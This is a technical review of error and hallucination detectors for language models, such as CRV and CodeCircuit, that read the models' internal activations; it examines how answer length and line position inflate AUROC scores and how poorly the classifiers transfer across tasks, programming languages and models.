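This is 5% for line 1, 40% for line 10 and 79% for line 30. A detector that used only the line number as its error score would perform as follows:

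| Lines per program | Programs with no error | Lines marked wrong | AUROC of line number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 24% | 68% |
| 20 | 36% | 39% | 71% |
| 30 | 21% | 50% | 75% |

This detector works without using the code's content because a later line inherits the errors of all the lines before it. Making errors rarer would barely weaken it. As the 5% risk approaches zero, the AUROC for ten-line programs falls only to 65%.

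In the 20-line example, which has about the same share of incorrect lines as the Java data, line number alone has an AUROC of 71%, higher than CodeCircuit's 68.06% on Java. CodeCircuit's C++ result is also close to what line number could achieve. Its Python result is harder to explain this way, because with 18% of lines wrong, line number's AUROC under the same model is at most about 68%, well below CodeCircuit's 79.89%.

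In real programs, the opening lines of a function are probably seldom wrong, which would make line number a better predictor than in the example. But a classifier that uses only graph statistics has to infer the line number from them, and task descriptions of different lengths would make that harder.

CodeCircuit's AUROC also rises with program length. On Python tasks, it goes from about 80 for 10-line programs to nearly 92 for 30-line programs. He et al. attribute this to the richer internal activations of longer sequences. The labelling rule would also produce a rise, although in the example it is only 7 points. MaxProb stayed flat as programs grew, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because there is no obvious reason for the model's confidence about its next token to track the line number.

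He and colleagues skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, which may also affect the results for long programs. If this limit covers the code written so far, the last line of a 30-line program could enter the data only if the program averaged at most 18 characters per line, even with no task description. The late lines that remain in the data may therefore come from unusual programs.

Line number might explain CodeCircuit's results, but this has not been tested. CodeCircuit's performance dropped sharply on languages it was not trained on, which counts against line number as the whole explanation, since the labelling rule was the same in all three languages. He and colleagues stored each line's position with its graph and label, so they could compute the AUROC of line number on their test sets without producing any new graphs.

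### Position in truncated reasoning

CRV avoids this particular problem by keeping each chain of thought only up to its first incorrect step. If each step has a constant 5% risk of error, 5% of the retained steps at every position are incorrect. Position then has an AUROC of 50%, compared with 68% to 75% under CodeCircuit's rule.

Truncation makes the incorrect step the last retained step of its solution, so within a single solution, any statistic that grows with the text would rank the error above all the correct steps. This doesn't affect an AUROC pooled over many solutions if the risk of an error is the same at every step, which is unlikely. For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues told the judge to accept introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step", which makes many first steps correct by rule. If every solution has five steps, the first can't be wrong, and each of the other four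 carries the same small risk, then position alone has an AUROC of about 60%.

Differences in difficulty could instead make late steps look safer, because the model fails early on many hard problems and the late steps that remain come disproportionately from easy ones. But hard problems may also be longer to begin with, so the net effect on GSM8K could go in either direction. A classifier built from decision trees could use the effect in either case.

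Length is a less likely explanation for CRV's results on arithmetic. CRV kept its advantage among problems with the same number of operators, which are all nearly the same length. A step's position in the solution could still vary, but position would have to predict errors extremely well to account for an AUROC of 92.47.

### Length in hallucination detection

Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length directly in *The Illusion of Progress*, a study of hallucinated answers. They tested detectors on answers to three sets of factual questions, using two models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama model is also the one used for CRV.

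To illustrate the problem, the table compares three of the detectors with three scores that use only the number of tokens. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and measures how widely their meanings are spread. Eigenscore measures the spread of the sampled answers' hidden states. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. The AUROCs are averages over the three datasets, and a language model judged whether each answer was correct.

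| Score | Correlation with length (Llama, Mistral) | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44, 0.63 | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Eigenscore | 0.83, 0.89 | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| Effective rank | 0.76, 0.80 | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Length of one answer | | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Mean length of sampled answers | | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Standard deviation of sampled lengths | | 75.1% | 61.0% |

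On Mistral, the length of a single answer does as well as Eigenscore. Eigenscore also correlates highly with length, which suggests that the two could be measuring much the same thing. Semantic entropy correlates less with length and outperforms all three length scores on both models, though by only 2 points on Llama.

Length can also affect the labels. Many researchers have labelled answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6. The combined score is 2 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29. At the common threshold of 0.3, which Janiak and colleagues used, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. In their data, answers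 of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, regardless of accuracy.

Janiak and colleagues then repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. With labels from ROUGE, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 85.2% to 96.4% after four repetitions. Detection had not improved, because the repetition added no new information.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that label errors independent of a detector's score add noise and pull its AUROC towards 50%, without favoring any particular method. They also showed that if the errors and the score both depend on a third factor, the measured AUROC is systematically too high or too low, and more data won't correct it.

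Different measures can easily share length as a factor. One common score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12. The longer answer looks far less certain even though every token was equally probable.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight such scores on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. Token and character counts were competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity. They came last when another language model judged the answers, the method that agreed best with human annotators. These results are less favorable to length than Janiak and colleagues' results, but the two are compatible. In both studies, the length of a single answer ranks low among the scores for some models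 under a language-model judge, and a score that ranks last can still be well above chance.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges because their errors depend less on length. This advice doesn't help with CodeCircuit, which already used such a judge. Its instructions to the judge introduce the dependence on position, so a more accurate judge would reproduce that dependence by following them more faithfully.

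### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues developed a version of AUROC that removes most of the effect of length. They needed it because length alone had an AUROC of 96%, 74% and 56% on their three benchmarks, which were HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), respectively.

In GPT-2, one spectral measure had a correlation of 0.78 with sequence length. Dividing the measure by the square root of the length overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.61.

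Their method first sorts the answers into bins of similar length. Within each bin, it fits a straight line that predicts the detector's score from length, and it keeps only the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted scores. It then computes an AUROC from the residuals in each bin and averages the results:

$$\text{AUROC}_{LC} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_b^{+}\,n_b^{-}}{\sum_{b'} n_{b'}^{+}\,n_{b'}^{-}}$$

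Here *n*<sub>b</sub><sup>+</sup> and *n*<sub>b</sub><sup>−</sup> are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in bin *b*. The weight *w*<sub>b</sub> is the bin's share of all possible pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer of similar length. Each bin must contain at least 25 such pairs.

The following invented example shows the effect on a detector that only distinguishes long answers from short ones:

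| | Hallucinated | Correct | Pairs within the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Short answers | 10 | 90 | 900 |

The pooled data contain 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 of them, the hallucinated answer is long and the correct one is short, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 1,800, both answers are in the same bin, so each pair counts as half. The ordinary AUROC is therefore 90%. Within each bin, every pair is a tie, so the length-controlled AUROC is 50%.

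This method also discards most of the data in the example, where only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs enter the length-controlled score. On HaluEval, short answers are almost never hallucinated and the longest quarter almost always are, so the controlled score depends mostly on answers of medium length. Dahlem and colleagues call these results the most confounded of the three.

Controlling for length lowered AUROCs by up to 28 points, depending on the type of measure. A conductance measure lost 13 points on HaluEval with Pythia-160M, a small open model, and measures based on hidden states lost about 9. The AUROC of output entropy hardly changed. The best attention measures kept AUROCs of 62% to 84%, so length accounted for much, but not all, of what they detected.

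These detectors classify whole answers to factual questions, and their scores don't apply to reasoning steps. But they show that length can substantially inflate an internal measure's score, and that a real signal can remain after controlling for length.

### Signals that survived a length check

Two studies from 2026 tested their own signals against length. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, studied models that reason in text about an image before they answer. They suspected that a model is more likely to be wrong when it sounds confident but has stopped attending to the image. Their regression includes length as a separate term:

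$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_V V + \beta_{EV}\,EV + \beta_L L$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *E* is the average entropy of the response, *V* is the attention to the image during reasoning and *L* is the length of the response. *E*, *V* and *L* are standardized, so below-average values are negative. When a model is unusually confident and pays unusually little attention to the image, *E* and *V* are both negative and their product is positive. A negative *β<sub>EV</sub>* then means that the combination makes a correct answer less likely than the two separate effects would imply.

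On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions with images, *β<sub>EV</sub>* was −0.41 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and both were statistically significant with length included in the regression. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, the effect was near zero or slightly positive. Raghu and Pandev suggest that a model can safely stop looking at a diagram once it has turned the problem into symbols. The length term removes only a linear effect on the log-odds, so a nonlinear effect of length could remain.

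*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses an even simpler signal, the model's confidence in the first meaningful token of a short factual answer. Confidence is one minus the normalized entropy of the 100 most likely tokens. Its average AUROC over three models and two datasets was 82.0%, slightly better than that of a method that samples ten extra answers and compares their meanings.

The correlation between this confidence and answer length was weak, between −0.11 and −0.25. When Gabriel and Wang controlled for whether the answer was correct, it shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on the PopQA dataset. On the other dataset, TriviaQA, it remained at about −0.18 for two of the three models.

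This check tests whether confidence tracks length among answers of equal correctness. It does not directly measure how well confidence predicts errors among answers of equal length, which matters more to a user. But the raw correlations between confidence and length are so weak that length could account for only a small part of the signal. The model also computes this confidence before it has written the rest of the answer, which makes length a less likely explanation. CRV's count of active features has neither advantage, since it is nearly proportional to the length of the text.

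### Length checks for reasoning steps

The simplest check for CRV or CodeCircuit is a baseline trained on length alone. Its inputs should include token counts for the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, and the step's position. It should use the same type of classifier as the full method so it can learn nonlinear relationships. If the baseline matched CRV's 70.17 on GSM8K, the graph would have no demonstrated advantage on that dataset. If it scored much lower, length could explain only part of CRV's performance.

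Matching goes further by comparing each incorrect step with a correct one of similar length and position. A researcher could have the model solve the same problem many times, then compare a wrong third step in one solution with a correct third step in another, which also holds the problem text constant. The share of pairs in which the incorrect step gets the higher score is a matched AUROC. CRV's GSM8K data suit this method well because they contain about 580 incorrect steps and more than 8,000 correct ones to match them with. For CodeCircuit, a researcher could pair a wrong eighth line with a correct eighth line from another program.

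Stratifying is a coarser form of matching. The researcher groups the steps by position or token count and calculates the AUROC within each group, as Dahlem and colleagues did with answers. Stratifying uses more of the data than strict matching does, but steps in a wide group can still differ in length, and narrow groups may contain too few errors.

Residualising a graph statistic means keeping only the part that length doesn't predict, as Zhou and colleagues did with code metrics. If the prediction is a straight line, much of the effect of length may remain. For the graphs with five edges per node, the density is 0.051 at 100 nodes, 0.017 at 300 and 0.005 at 1,000. The best straight line fitted to these three points leaves residuals of 0.011, −0.014 and 0.003, so a decision tree could still tell the medium-sized graph from the other two. A line fitted to the logarithms of density and size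 would leave almost no residual. Because each of the 55 statistics relates to length in its own way, a researcher should check that a classifier can't predict length from the residuals.

All four checks raise the question of whether length is a confounder or a mediator, as with class size. The answer may differ between parts of the text. The problem and the earlier steps come before the error, so the error can't have made them longer, although earlier confusion might have. The length of the step itself is more ambiguous, because a confused model may write more. A researcher could therefore control first for the length of the text before the step, then report separately how much the result changes when the step's own length is added.

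## Transfer to new projects, tasks and models

Controlling for length makes a classifier's score on one dataset easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the classifier will work elsewhere. Users often have labels for one kind of problem and want warnings about another, or switch to a new model whose mistakes nobody has labeled. They then need the classifier to transfer, which means working in the new setting without retraining.

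### Why transfer fails

A classifier can fail in a new setting for three reasons, which often occur together:

- **Input shift.** The measurements take different values, although any given value still carries the same risk of error. On GSM8K, CRV's count of active features runs from about 0.5 to 2 million, at roughly 4,096 per token. The prompts from GAIA2, a set of tasks for AI agents, in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, average 12,374 tokens, which would give a count of about 50 million. A decision tree trained on GSM8K would have all its thresholds for this count below 2 million. Every step of an agent task would land above all of them, so the count could no longer separate one step from another.
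- **Error-rate shift.** Mistakes become more or less common, but correct steps still look like correct steps and incorrect ones like incorrect ones.
- **Changed relation.** The same measurement now goes with a different risk of error. The relation can weaken, disappear or reverse, so that high values warn of errors in one setting and low values do in the other.

Error-rate shift is the mildest of these for a detector that only ranks steps. If *x* is the list of graph statistics and π is the share of incorrect steps, Bayes' rule gives

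$$\frac{P(\text{incorrect} \mid x)}{P(\text{correct} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{incorrect})}{p(x \mid \text{correct})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A pure error-rate shift changes only the last factor, which is the same for every step. Going from arithmetic (1.2% of steps incorrect) to GSM8K (6.6%) would multiply each step's odds of being incorrect by about 5.8. A step with a 10% risk at the lower rate would have a 39% risk at the higher one. The estimated probabilities would be wrong and the precision would change, but the ranking of steps by risk would stay the same, and so would the AUROC.

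Input shift can leave the AUROC unchanged or move it toward 50%. The AUROC can also fall below 50% if the true relation is curved and the new data lie past the point where it reverses direction. A researcher can detect input shift without labels by comparing the measurements in the two settings, but detecting a changed relation requires labeled examples from the new setting.

### Defect prediction across projects

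New software projects have no record of past bugs to learn from, so engineers have long wanted to use defect-prediction models trained on other projects. *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and three other researchers, 2009) tested this approach on 28 datasets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Eclipse and several Microsoft products. The researchers ran all 622 valid combinations of one dataset for training and another for testing, and counted a prediction as successful if its precision, recall and accuracy all exceeded 0.75. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded.

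Transfer between two projects could also work much better in one direction than in the other. A model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A model trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox. For every 100 defective parts of Firefox, it flagged only about seven parts, four of them correctly. The model may have ranked Firefox's code badly, or it may have ranked the code reasonably well but scored nearly all of it below a threshold set for Internet Explorer. Precision and recall can't distinguish these explanations, but an AUROC could, because it measures ranking without depending on a threshold.

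The measurements were mostly ratios, such as lines added divided by total lines, but dividing by size was not enough to make projects comparable. Choosing a similar project did not reliably help either. Accuracy was higher when both projects came from the same domain, such as web browsers, but precision and recall did not change significantly. When both projects used the same programming language, accuracy was higher but recall was lower.

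The success rate looks less poor when compared with results from within a single project. Zimmermann lists six kinds of measurement that researchers had used for same-project prediction. Only two of them, code changes and the structure of the organization that wrote the code, exceeded 75% on both precision and recall. Many of the 622 combinations may therefore have failed because the bar was high, as well as because the model came from another project.

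### Similarity filters and standardization

Many proposed repairs use the new project's measurements but none of its labels. One approach is to train only on data that resemble the new project. For each module of that project, Turhan and colleagues selected the ten most similar modules from other projects and trained on those. Zhimin He and colleagues selected whole projects. They trained a classifier to distinguish each candidate project from the new one, and kept the candidates for which it was least accurate.

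Ma and colleagues kept all the training data but gave similar modules more weight. If there are *p* metrics and a module's values fall within the new project's range on *s* of them, its weight is

$$w = \frac{s}{(p-s+1)^2}$$

With 20 metrics, a module that falls within the range on all of them gets a weight of 20, while a module that falls within the range on only ten gets a weight of 10/121, or about 0.08.

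Standardization rescales the measurements instead. Watanabe and colleagues multiplied each metric by the ratio of the two projects' means. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu took logarithms and then shifted the values so that the medians matched. In outline, a measurement *x* from the new project becomes

$$x' = \log(1+x) + \text{median}_{\text{training}} - \text{median}_{\text{new}}$$

where both medians are of the logged values. If the typical file has 100 lines in the training project and 300 in the new one, a 300-line file in the new project gets the same value as a 100-line file in the old one.

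All of these methods address input shift, and none can detect that the relation between a feature and the outcome has reversed. They could make predictions worse if the difference between projects is meaningful, for example if files in the new project are more defective because they are longer.

Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) tested 24 approaches to cross-project defect prediction on five collections of data in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*. The method of Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu, one of the oldest, ranked first. Yuming Zhou then noticed that some approaches with better average scores had worse ranks. Herbold and colleagues traced this to their code, which had used the wrong output of a statistics package, and published new rankings in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017).

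Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's method kept first place, but three approaches that had been close behind it, including those of Turhan and Watanabe, dropped out of the leading group. The correction also made the repairs look worse against the simplest alternative, training on the pooled data from all other projects unchanged. Six approaches ranked above this baseline and 17 below it. Training within the same project moved up from the lower middle to a close second.

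Transfer lowered performance much more on some collections than on others. On AEEEM, models trained within the project had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 77% for Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's method and 72% for pooling. On NetGene, the figures were 86%, 68% and 63%. NetGene includes network metrics, which also did not help when models were applied to other projects in Gong and colleagues' study. Some of the gap may be artificial, because the models trained within a project were tested by cross-validation, and random splits can make network metrics look more predictive than they are.

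These AUROCs are well above chance, but almost no predictions met Zimmermann's standard of 0.75 on all three scores. Herbold and colleagues found that at least one cross-project approach met it on 10 of 86 software releases, nine of which had fewer than 100 modules. Even the best classifier trained within the project met it on only 11 releases.

A rule that flags every module as defective met the standard on four releases, and no approach met it more often. The rule's recall is 100%, and its precision and accuracy both equal the share of defective modules, so it succeeds wherever at least three-quarters of the modules are defective. That share was 99% in one release of Xalan, a Java program, and 31% in another project in the same collection. When the share varies this much, a success rate based on precision and accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned anything transferable.

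### Size as a transferable predictor

*How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (Zhou et al., 2018) compared published cross-project models with two rules that rank modules by size alone and so need no training data. ManualDown treats larger modules as more likely to be defective, and ManualUp treats smaller ones as more likely. On the same data and metrics as the original studies, these rules did as well as or better than most of the published models, including many recent ones.

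The two opposite rules can both do well because they suit different scores. ManualDown has the advantage when the score counts defective modules found, and ManualUp has it when each line a reviewer reads lowers the score.

Zhou and colleagues took the published models' results from the original papers instead of rerunning the models, so their comparison depends on those papers' choices. The comparison still sets a sensible minimum for graph classifiers. If a classifier trained on arithmetic can't beat a ranking of GSM8K steps by token count, its training added nothing useful on the new task. Researchers should report the ranking both longest first and shortest first, because length predicts error less reliably in language models than in software.

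### CRV on other reasoning tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained CRV on each of their three datasets and tested it on the other two. The table gives all their results, with the best baseline by AUROC for each dataset. The baselines need no training on any of the tasks.

| Tested on | Trained on | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | None (MaxProb baseline) | 58.81 | 0.34 | 95.20 |
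| Boolean | GSM8K | 45.77 | 0.21 | 97.28 |
| Boolean | Arithmetic | 61.58 | 0.51 | 87.55 |
| Boolean | All three | 65.18 | 0.65 | 80.15 |
| Boolean | Boolean | 75.87 | 0.97 | 79.17 |
| Arithmetic | None (Energy baseline) | 76.45 | 5.59 | 73.86 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 55.11 | 1.50 | 91.91 |
| Arithmetic | Boolean | 69.59 | 2.64 | 72.87 |
| Arithmetic | All three | 90.51 | 30.57 | 44.23 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 92.47 | 28.92 | 37.09 |
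| GSM8K | None (Energy baseline) | 62.55 | 9.11 | 86.34 |
| GSM8K | Boolean | 44.37 | 6.33 | 95.71 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 57.04 | 7.85 | 94.37 |
| GSM8K | All three | 70.62 | 12.66 | 80.22 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 70.17 | 14.3 | 79.61 |

Only one of the six transfers beats the best baseline's AUROC. CRV trained on arithmetic scores 61.58 on Boolean problems, less than three points above MaxProb. The same classifier scores 57.04 on GSM8K, while Energy reaches 62.55 without labels. CRV trained on Boolean problems scores 69.59 on arithmetic, well above chance but almost seven points below Energy.

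The share of incorrect steps differs more than thirtyfold between Boolean problems and GSM8K, but this can't explain these AUROCs because it alone would leave the ranking unchanged. Either the statistics take different values on different tasks, or they relate to errors differently, or both.

The two synthetic tasks transfer to each other better than either does to GSM8K, although Arithmetic and GSM8K have the most content in common, because solving a word problem involves the same additions and multiplications. Both synthetic tasks consist of nested expressions with the same numbers of operators, so their texts have a similar format and length. The classifier would transfer this way if it depended more on the form of the text than on the kind of mistake. Another possible explanation is that both synthetic tasks involve errors in the order of operations, which word problems seldom produce.

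Training on Boolean problems and testing on GSM8K gives an AUROC of 44.37, and the reverse gives 45.77. Below 50%, the classifier tends to give incorrect steps lower error scores than correct ones, so a user would do better to reverse its warnings. Chance could account for part of this. When incorrect steps are rare, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{12\,n}}$$

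where *n* is the number of incorrect steps in the test. If the tests used every incorrect step, this would be 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on Boolean problems. If they used only a fifth of the data, it would be 2.7 and 4.1 points. The reversal on GSM8K is therefore probably real, but the one on Boolean problems could be noise.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning produce distinct patterns in the model's computation. The results fit this, but they would look much the same if the classifier had learned accidental features of each dataset, since the three datasets also differ in their prompts, length and labeling. Transfer between datasets that require the same kind of reasoning would be a better test. A classifier trained on GSM8K could be tested on another set of grade-school word problems, and one trained on arithmetic with five operators could be tested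 on expressions with ten. If the classifiers failed there too, the patterns they had learned would be specific to the dataset rather than to the kind of reasoning.

A researcher could also compute the AUROC of each of the 55 statistics on each task to check whether its relation to failure changes. A statistic that has an AUROC of 65% on one task and 35% on another has reversed direction. If most statistics keep their direction but their values differ between tasks, standardizing them within each task might restore some of the lost performance.

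### The combined classifier

Zhao and colleagues also trained one classifier on all three datasets together. It scores 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, close to the scores of classifiers trained on each task alone. They take this as evidence that a single classifier can learn several kinds of error.

This result is useful to anyone who has labels for every task, but it doesn't test transfer, because the training data include the tested task. Decision trees can also reach such scores without finding anything the tasks have in common. They could use the number of active features to guess whether a step comes from, say, a word problem or a Boolean expression, then apply separate rules to each task. Such a model would amount to three separate classifiers and would do no better than they would on a fourth task.

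The combined classifier's AUROC on GSM8K is slightly higher, at 70.62 compared with 70.17, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the synthetic tasks might help with word problems. However, its AUPR and FPR@95 on GSM8K are both slightly worse, so the improvement is not consistent across metrics. On Boolean problems, its AUROC falls by more than ten points. This may be because fewer than a tenth of the incorrect steps in the combined data are Boolean, so fitting them does little to reduce the training loss.

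Leaving one task out would turn this into a test of transfer. The researcher would train on arithmetic and GSM8K, test on Boolean problems, and then repeat with each of the other tasks held out. Variety in the training data might discourage rules that work on only one dataset. If the classifier scored higher on the held-out task than either single-task classifier and the best baseline, the tasks would share some sign of error that training on one task had missed. If it scored near 50%, the combined classifier's good results would probably come from separate rules for each task. Three tasks allow only three such tests, so a firm conclusion would require more datasets.

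### CodeCircuit on other programming languages

He et al. tested CodeCircuit across Python, Java and C++. They report "robust zero-shot generalization capabilities", where zero-shot means without training on the test language, and conclude that code errors have universal structural signs. Their transfer table compares CodeCircuit only with MaxProb, although their main results include seven other baselines. The table below adds the strongest of the eight baselines for each language.

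| Tested on | Trained on | CodeCircuit's AUROC | MaxProb | Strongest baseline | Margin over strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Java | 55.42 | 51.25 | 51.42 (Entropy) | +4.00 |
| Python | C++ | 53.18 | 51.25 | 51.42 (Entropy) | +1.76 |
| Java | Python | 62.15 | 56.29 | 57.52 (Energy) | +4.63 |
| Java | C++ | 58.74 | 56.29 | 57.52 (Energy) | +1.22 |
| C++ | Java | 59.33 | 54.06 | 59.07 (CoE-R) | +0.26 |
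| C++ | Python | 57.10 | 54.06 | 59.07 (CoE-R) | −1.97 |

CodeCircuit beats MaxProb in all six transfers, by 2 to 6 points. It beats the strongest of eight baselines in five of them, though in one by only 0.26 points. CoE-R, which measures how the model's hidden states change from layer to layer, does about as well as CodeCircuit on C++ without any training. The comparison with the strongest baseline slightly favors the baselines, because the strongest is chosen after the results are known.

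CodeCircuit does less well on the other two scores. It beats the best baseline on AUPR in two of the six transfers, both on Java, and on FPR@95 in two, both on C++. To catch 95% of incorrect lines in a new language, it would also have to flag 88% to 96% of the correct ones.

The word "robust" is therefore hard to justify. On Python, the AUROC falls from 79.89 with training on Python to 55.42 at best with training on other languages, so less than a fifth of the advantage over chance remains. The 53.18 for training on C++ could be due to chance, since it is close to 50 and there are only about 270 incorrect Python lines. The results on Java are the strongest evidence for some shared signal, since the classifier trained on Python keeps about two-thirds of its advantage over chance.

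Even that signal might not reflect faulty logic. The Java and C++ tasks are translations of the Python ones, so these tests cover new languages but not new problems. The labeling rule tends to mark late lines as incorrect in every language. A classifier that learned to recognize late lines would therefore keep some of its accuracy in a new language, and it would lose some because lines in Java and C++ leave different amounts of text in the graph. Testing on new problems in the same language, and repeating the transfers with lines matched by position, would separate these possibilities.

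### Moving a classifier to another model

Neither study tests transfer between models. Zhao and colleagues used only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while He and colleagues used only Gemma-2-2B-it and describe their findings as holding "within a fixed model".

CRV's classifier has 55 inputs, and 32 of them are feature counts, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It would need changes to accept graphs from models with a different number of layers, such as Phi-4 with 40 or Qwen3-32B with 64. A researcher could match layers by relative depth, pairing layer 16 of 32 with layer 32 of 64, but layers at the same relative depth may not serve the same function. Mistral 7B also has 32 layers, so its graphs would fit the classifier, but its tenth layer may not serve the same function as Llama's.

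Researchers have to train a new set of transcoders for each model, and the number of active features per token can differ between sets. A count of a million active features could therefore come from a long text in one model and a much shorter one in another. Converting each count to a percentile within its own model would put the counts on a common scale, but a high percentile might still not indicate the same risk in both models.

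*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* builds its graphs from a model's hidden states instead of using transcoders, so the same method works on all the models the paper covers. The graphs trace why a model prefers a wrong token to a correct one. The researcher must already know the right answer to build them, so they can't be used to detect unknown failures.

Those graphs suggest that broad regions of a model are easier to compare than single layers. Across 23 failures of Qwen3-0.6B, the surrounding text's influence on the final token was proportionally greatest in the middle third of the layers. The largest changes in the sources of influence on that token tended to come in the last quarter. The researchers scale these regions in proportion to depth for other models.

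Running larger Qwen3 models on the same cases changed the numbers substantially. In one number theory problem, the average absolute contribution of the first token fell from 0.145 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.041 in the 8-billion-parameter model, so a threshold suited to the small model would suit the large one poorly. Some contributions also changed sign, but this happened when the larger model had switched to the right answer, so it does not show that the same kind of error produces opposite signs in different models.

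### Signals that reverse direction

Dahlem and colleagues found clearer evidence that a signal can change direction between datasets. In Pythia-160M, the difference in conductance between hallucinated and correct answers had a Cohen's *d* of −2.6 on HaluEval but +0.3 on MedHallu. A detector that treated low conductance as a warning would work on the first benchmark and do worse than chance on the second.

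Dahlem and colleagues explain the reversal by two kinds of failure. A model can concentrate its attention on too few tokens, which lowers conductance, or spread its attention too thinly, which raises conductance. When they sorted all answers into thirds by conductance, 47.5% of the hallucinations on HaluEval fell in the lowest third, and 45.1% of those on MedHallu fell in the highest. Both shares are noticeably above the 33% expected from an even spread, but more than half of the hallucinations on each benchmark fall outside the predicted third.

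Answer length may contribute to the reversal. Longer answers are more often hallucinated on HaluEval (a correlation of +0.70) but slightly less often on MedHallu (−0.21). If conductance tends to fall as answers get longer, length alone would push the two results in opposite directions. Dahlem and colleagues report that the reversal persists when they control for length, though that control is least reliable on HaluEval.

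The direction of the association between a graph statistic and reasoning failure can vary even within one benchmark. For conductance, the direction was the same in every group of answers of similar length in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Dahlem and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to errors in estimating conductance on short texts.

They handle reversals by reporting max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), which turns a score of 30% into 70%. This measures how informative the signal is once someone knows its direction, but not how well a detector transfers, since a detector applied to a new setting with the wrong direction would score 30%. The adjusted score also never falls below 50%, so even noise looks slightly informative.

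Dahlem and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 labeled examples are enough to set the direction for a new dataset. That is a modest requirement when half of the examples are hallucinations, but reasoning errors can be much rarer. On CRV's Boolean problems, only 0.2% of steps are wrong, so finding 25 errors would mean labeling about 12,500 steps.

### Differences between architectures

Signals also change direction between models on the same data. Dahlem and colleagues' measure of attention asymmetry worked well on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 82% for Pythia-160M and 78% for Flan-T5's decoder. But correct answers had less asymmetric attention than hallucinated ones in Flan-T5 and more asymmetric attention in Pythia. The signal was weak in the newer models they tried, with AUROCs between 54% and 65%. Within the Pythia family, it was strong only in the 160M model.

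Conductance and a related measure of bottlenecks gave more consistent results. On HaluEval, their AUROCs stayed between 66% and 79% across five newer models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1 8B. Dahlem and colleagues call this transfer, but they computed the measures afresh on each model and used labels to choose the direction. The result is encouraging because it shows that several models contain similar information, but it does not show that a threshold or classifier fitted on one model would work on another.

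In all four models that Jalilifard and colleagues tested, most attention heads in the last layer had lower curvature for hallucinated answers, a sign of a bottleneck. In earlier layers, this pattern was clear in Llama and Mistral but not in Phi-4 or Qwen3-32B. The relationship between self-attention and hallucination even reversed between models, as the earlier comparison showed.

Measures from the last layer may therefore be the best candidates for transfer. The full detector is a poor candidate because it uses four numbers for each attention head, and the heads of one model have no natural counterparts in another. The number of inputs also differs between models. Before compression, it is 4,096 for Llama, 6,400 for Phi-4 and 16,384 for Qwen3-32B.

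### Activation probes

A probe trained directly on hidden states might generalize better than a graph classifier, because it doesn't depend on transcoders, pruning or the number of nodes. Existing comparisons with graph methods don't show whether it does.

Zhao and colleagues' two probes had AUROCs between 53% and 56% on the tasks they were trained on. This is barely above chance (50%), so we would learn almost nothing from testing whether they transfer. Their weakness may also be specific to their design, which averages the hidden states over a whole step and so blurs any brief sign of an error.

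Hidden states look more promising in Dahlem and colleagues' tests on hallucinations. A score based on how widely the hidden states vary was best or tied for best in 7 of 11 model-dataset combinations, with AUROCs of 62% to 72% after length control. But this score uses a fixed formula, so it can't learn rules that hold only in its training data, which is the main risk of a trained probe. EigenTrack, a trained classifier that uses the spectra of internal states, scored at most 63% on HaluEval with the small models and close to chance in most cases on the other two benchmarks. Dahlem and colleagues suspect overfitting, though the answers may also have been too short for the method.

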